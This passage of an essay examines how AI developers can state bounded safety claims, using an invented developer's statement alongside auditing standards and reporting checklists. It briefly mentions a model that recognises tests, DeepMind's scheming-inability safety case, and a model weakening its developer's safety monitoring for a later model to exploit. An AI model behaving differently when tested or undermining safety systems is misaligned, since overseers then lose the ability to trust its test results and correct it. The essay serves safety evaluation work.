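3. Harms: Severe harm means at least 100 deaths, or losses above $1 billion, from one incident. A failure is a reply that at least two of three expert graders think would substantially help someone cause severe harm.
4. Search: Two teams, one from outside the company, each spent six weeks listing ways the model could lead to severe harm. Neither saw the other's list. They found 24 and 20 risk pathways, with 16 in common, so they found 28 in all.
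5. Result: Outside testers wrote 50,000 requests about 21 of these pathways. We drew 600 at random, sent each one once, and saw no failures. We are 95% confident that the model would fail on fewer than 0.5% of the requests in this pool. A copy of the model that we had trained to comply failed on 540 of the same 600.
6. Known gaps: We did not test the other seven pathways, which include sabotage of our own safety research. We also did not test attackers who adapt over many attempts.
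7. Accepted doubts: The model may have recognised some requests as tests. We found signs of this in 4% of trials. Even if it behaved well only because of that, the limit would rise only to about 0.52%.
8. Allowance for what we missed: The overlap between the lists suggests about 30 pathways in total, so we have probably missed at least two. We put the yearly chance of severe harm through the 28 known pathways at 1 in 20,000, and plan for 1 in 4,000 to allow for the rest.
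9. Expiry: This statement lapses on 1 December. It lapses sooner if we change the model, its filters, its tools or its users, if anyone shows us a new pathway to severe harm, or if a failure occurs in real use.

The estimate of 30 pathways comes from capture–recapture (24 × 20 / 16), and the 0.5% limit comes from the formula for a test with no failures.

### What has to stand behind each part

| Part | Evidence the developer needs | What a reader can check |
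|---|---|---|
| System | A record of the exact version and settings tested | Whether it matches the product on sale |
| Use and users | Access rules, and proof that they work | Whether the reader's own use is covered |
| Harms | Definitions, grading rules and graders' scores | Whether a given accident would count |
| Search | Both lists, with dates, hours and team members | Whether a feared pathway is missing |
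| Result | Counts, the pool of requests and the control's results | The arithmetic, and a fresh sample from the pool |
| Known gaps | A comparison of the tests with the list | What to test before relying on the model |
| Accepted doubts | A reason for accepting each one | Whether the reason is good enough |
| Allowance | The overlap, and the record of similar systems | Whether another assumption would change the decision |
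| Expiry | A log of changes and incidents | Whether the statement still applies |

Someone has to choose the numbers in the definition of harm. Google DeepMind has written that society, not the company, should decide whether a harm is severe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues in response that, until society agrees, a developer must state the scale of harm its safety case covers. The threshold of 100 deaths is arbitrary, but because it is stated, readers can question it, for example by asking about an accident that kills 99 people.

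Hawkins and colleagues require at least one of two reasons for accepting a doubt: it is unlikely to be true, or it would hardly weaken the argument if it were. For example, they accept the doubt that a patient might have altered an insulin pump, because nobody has reported such tampering and the pump's own checks would probably reveal it. The invented developer gives only the second kind of reason, and a reader could fairly object that its tools may detect only some of the trials in which the model recognised a test.

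The allowance is the weakest part. The figure of 1 in 20,000 is a judgement rather than a test result. The developer then added four times that figure to allow for missed risks, following Benjamin and colleagues. Publishing the multiple at least lets readers try a different one. Benjamin and colleagues' highest multiple, nine, would make the total 1 in 2,000.

An expiry date alone would not be enough, because developers work hard to improve some of the abilities that their safety claims assume are missing. Situational awareness, for example, makes a model more useful. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case therefore wanted it to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

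### Two checklists for reporting tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things that a developer should report about benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They cover the threat, the test and its grading, the effort to bring out the model's abilities, the results, comparisons with people, and the interpretation. For each item, a report earns one point, half a point or nothing. For example, the developer must state which version it tested and whether that is the version it released. If it tested only an earlier version, it earns the full point only if it also estimates how much the two versions differ.

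Following most of STREAM would improve the invented statement, even though STREAM was not written for tests of refusals like the 600 requests. The statement omits a sample request, the graders' qualifications, how often the graders disagreed, and how long staff had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues note that some past releases allowed only hours or days for this.

They also ask what result would have changed the developer's mind, which is what Mowshowitz wanted to know about Mythos 5.2. In their fictional example, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would lead to more testing.

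A developer can't safely publish everything on the list. A full description of 28 ways to cause mass death might help someone carry one out. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show such details to an independent body, which then confirms in the report what it has seen. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details with outside organisations such as government AI safety institutes. Publishing more would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

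STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could earn every point with a badly flawed test as long as the report gave readers enough information to see the flaws.

Kaur's reporting template is more statistical. It has 22 entries, and completing them separately for each category of harm, as the template requires, would expose a serious weakness in the invented statement. The 600 requests cover 21 pathways, or about 29 requests each if they were evenly spread. The 95% limit for any single pathway is then about 10%, compared with 0.5% for all the requests together. If one of the 21 pathways is help with a biological weapon, the 0.5% figure is badly misleading.

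The developer should also state the strongest claim that the test supports. If the worrying failure rate is 1 in 100, 600 clean trials are enough for a tenfold increase in the odds that the model is safer than that, but not a hundredfold increase. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the same trials cannot even double the odds, and Kaur would have the developer claim only the upper limit. If a harm is too rare for any feasible benchmark, the developer should say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

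Kaur thinks developers already hold all the data that the template requires, which seems optimistic. One entry is the distance between the test requests and each kind of real use, including deliberate attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. A developer could search its own traffic, but would find only the attacks it had detected.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors have a standard way to tell readers how much checking supports a conclusion. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results, defines two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states the conclusion directly. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything suggested a material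 error.

ICAEW's *limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from a British accountancy body, gives sample wording for both levels. The reasonable assurance conclusion is worded positively and includes "in our opinion", while the limited one includes "nothing came to our attention". Neither level is absolute, because the risk of a wrong conclusion is never zero.

"We saw no failures" has the same form as a limited-assurance conclusion. ICAEW explains that the value of such a conclusion depends on how much the auditor has to go on. An auditor who reviews a company's half-year accounts already knows the company from its annual audit, so a few enquiries can reveal a lot. An auditor who reviews a carbon footprint that one employee calculated on a spreadsheet has much less to go on. Testing a new AI model is probably closer to the carbon footprint review, since the developer has little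 experience of how that model behaves.

AI developers could usefully adopt two of the auditors' rules. First, a limited-assurance report must state that it gives substantially less assurance than fuller work would have. Second, an auditor who set out to give reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance just because the evidence fell short. Under the second rule, a developer that tried and failed to show that its model cannot help anyone make a weapon should mention the failed attempt if it publishes "we found no evidence that it can."

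*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels for outside assessments of AI companies. The hypothetical developer cannot award itself any of these levels, because assurance in this sense has to come from someone who is not responsible for what is being examined.

### A scope drawn around what passed

Suppose the developer had first tested its model in several languages. The model did well in English but gave harmful replies to 6 of 60 requests in Welsh, so the developer limited its statement to English. The statement is still true, but the chat service will answer anyone who writes in Welsh.

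Narrowing a claim can be honest. Hawkins and colleagues list limiting how people use a system as one proper response to a gap in the evidence. If the developer had also blocked requests in Welsh, the narrower claim would describe a narrower product. Readers should therefore compare the scope of a claim with what the product lets people do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* similarly suggests asking whether a safety case holds together only because its authors narrowed the system's boundary.

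Auditors face the same problem when a company hires them to examine part of its work. The IAASB gives the example of a company that wants a report on its successful environmental programmes. The auditor may need to consider whether the company is leaving out more important programmes with worse results. The auditor should also consider who chose the criteria and why the company left anything out.

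The best protection is to have someone outside the company help set the scope before anyone runs the tests. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' fictional examples, a developer tells the British and American government AI institutes in advance what would raise its risk rating. The rating goes up if the model meets any three of five conditions, including that red-teamers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. Kaur also proposes that developers register the harms they will test for, how they will sample, and how they will decide. Outside evaluators would then judge whether the planned test could support the planned claim. The reviewers of DeepMind's case add that outsiders should write their own list of risk pathways and compare it with the developer's.

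None of this stops a developer from running the tests privately first and registering only those it expects to pass. An outside evaluator can make that harder, but may be reluctant to object if the developer is paying it. A fixed scope must also allow for surprises. McCaslin and colleagues let developers change their interpretation later if they acknowledge the change. Auditors who agree to change the terms of their work may not ignore evidence they gathered before the change, so under that rule the Welsh results would have to count.

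### Limits that readers drop

A customer who reads the statement might tell a colleague that the model fails less than 0.5% of the time, and the colleague might write "99.5% safe" in a presentation. The claim now seems to cover every language, every user and every kind of attack, although nobody has lied. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens to AI safety claims.

Developers can make it less likely that a claim loses its limits when shortened by writing the short version themselves, with the limits in the same sentence as the number: "We saw no failures in 600 English test requests, but we have not tested other languages or attackers who keep trying." It also helps to keep the limits in the same document as the claim. McCaslin and colleagues give no credit for information that a developer has published only elsewhere.

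Auditors have a stricter rule when the law dictates the wording of their report. They must consider whether readers might misunderstand the conclusion. If no extra explanation would prevent that, they must refuse the work unless the law requires it. A developer that followed this rule would leave out the 0.5% figure if it found no way to present the figure without misleading people.

Caveats can also become so general that readers learn to skip them. "Test results may not reflect real-world behaviour" is true of every model, so it gives readers no information about the one being tested. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this in STREAM by avoiding vague questions. For example, they would ask whether a report describes the question-writers' experience, rather than whether it describes how the developer built the test.

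*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* offers a way to identify the caveats that matter. The person who decides on a release keeps a register of what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. If it does, they must resolve it, justify relying on someone who does understand it, or not go ahead. A developer could do the same with known gaps by stating what it did about each one, as in "We did not test attackers who keep trying, so we limit each account to 200 requests a day." A sentence that specific would be hard to copy into the next report without checking that it was still true.

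### Gaps between claims

Most developers will publish several bounded claims, perhaps one for each type of harm. Suppose ten teams each report a 95% upper limit, based on independent tests. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of them is too low could be as high as

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If the developer wants 95% confidence in all ten limits together, each team needs about 99.5% confidence in its own limit. That takes roughly 1.8 times as many trials without a failure as 95% confidence does.

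Two claims can also both be true and still leave a harm uncovered. The reviewers of DeepMind's case describe one way this could happen. A current model might weaken the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, without causing severe harm itself. A later model could then exploit the weakness. The claim about the current model would be correct, and the tests of the later model could be accurate too, but the second safety case would rest on the assumption that the company's monitoring still worked.

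Someone therefore has to look at the claims together. The reviewers recommend finding out which part of the overall risk each safety case is meant to cover and how the cases fit together. A developer could put all its claims in one table and ask an outside team to look for accidents that no claim covers, or that involve two claims at once. That search can also miss things, but it makes someone responsible for finding the gaps.

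### The risks outside the scope

The most serious objection to bounded claims is that a developer cannot confine a released model to the scope of its safety statement. Once the chat model is public, people also face the risks outside that scope: accidents that kill 99 people, the seven untested pathways, and whatever both teams failed to imagine. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model. If it treats everything outside the statement as harmless, it is making an unwritten completeness claim, which is worse than a written one.

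The objection is correct, and better wording cannot remove it. But the person who decides on a particular release only has to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, given the release's benefits and the chance of stopping it in time. They can do this without believing that nothing is missing. A named person needs to be responsible for that judgement.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* would have the decision's owner sign a statement that they understand enough to make it. The owner would mark which parts of the safety case they can defend themselves and which they take on trust. They would also explain why they chose this decision over the alternatives, since someone could understand the case perfectly and never ask whether a smaller release would do. One test the paper suggests is whether the owner can defend the case without help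 from an AI. The paper has not tried these tests on real decision-makers, so it is unclear how well they work. The owner also needs the power to delay a release, because without it the role only provides someone to blame afterwards.

A staged release makes the owner's judgement easier. Suppose the developer starts with 2,000 customers, who have 20,000 conversations in the first four weeks. A problem that occurs once in 5,000 conversations has a 98% chance of appearing. A problem that occurs once in a million has only a 2% chance, so four weeks without a problem is weak evidence about rare disasters. Staging also depends on being able to withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights usually cannot get them back, so it has to be much surer of the model's safety before release.

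Monitoring can detect harms that nobody listed, if someone has decided in advance what to look for and what to do about it. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, a developer expects users to get about 1.3 times the performance out of its model within a few months of release, so it starts stricter monitoring on the first day and plans to add further safeguards if it sees credible signs of misuse. But monitoring also has a limited scope, as Anthropic's unfiltered contractor conversations showed.

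The invented statement therefore needs a tenth part:

10. Remaining risk: Our chief risk officer, who has signed below, judges the risks outside this statement acceptable for a four-week release to 2,000 customers. She can withdraw the model without anyone's approval, and will publish her reasons before we extend the release.

A reader can check who signed, whether she really has that power, and whether the company kept to the limit of 2,000 customers. Her judgement about the unknown risks may still be wrong, but far fewer people would be exposed to the mistake than if the company had released the model to everyone on the first day.
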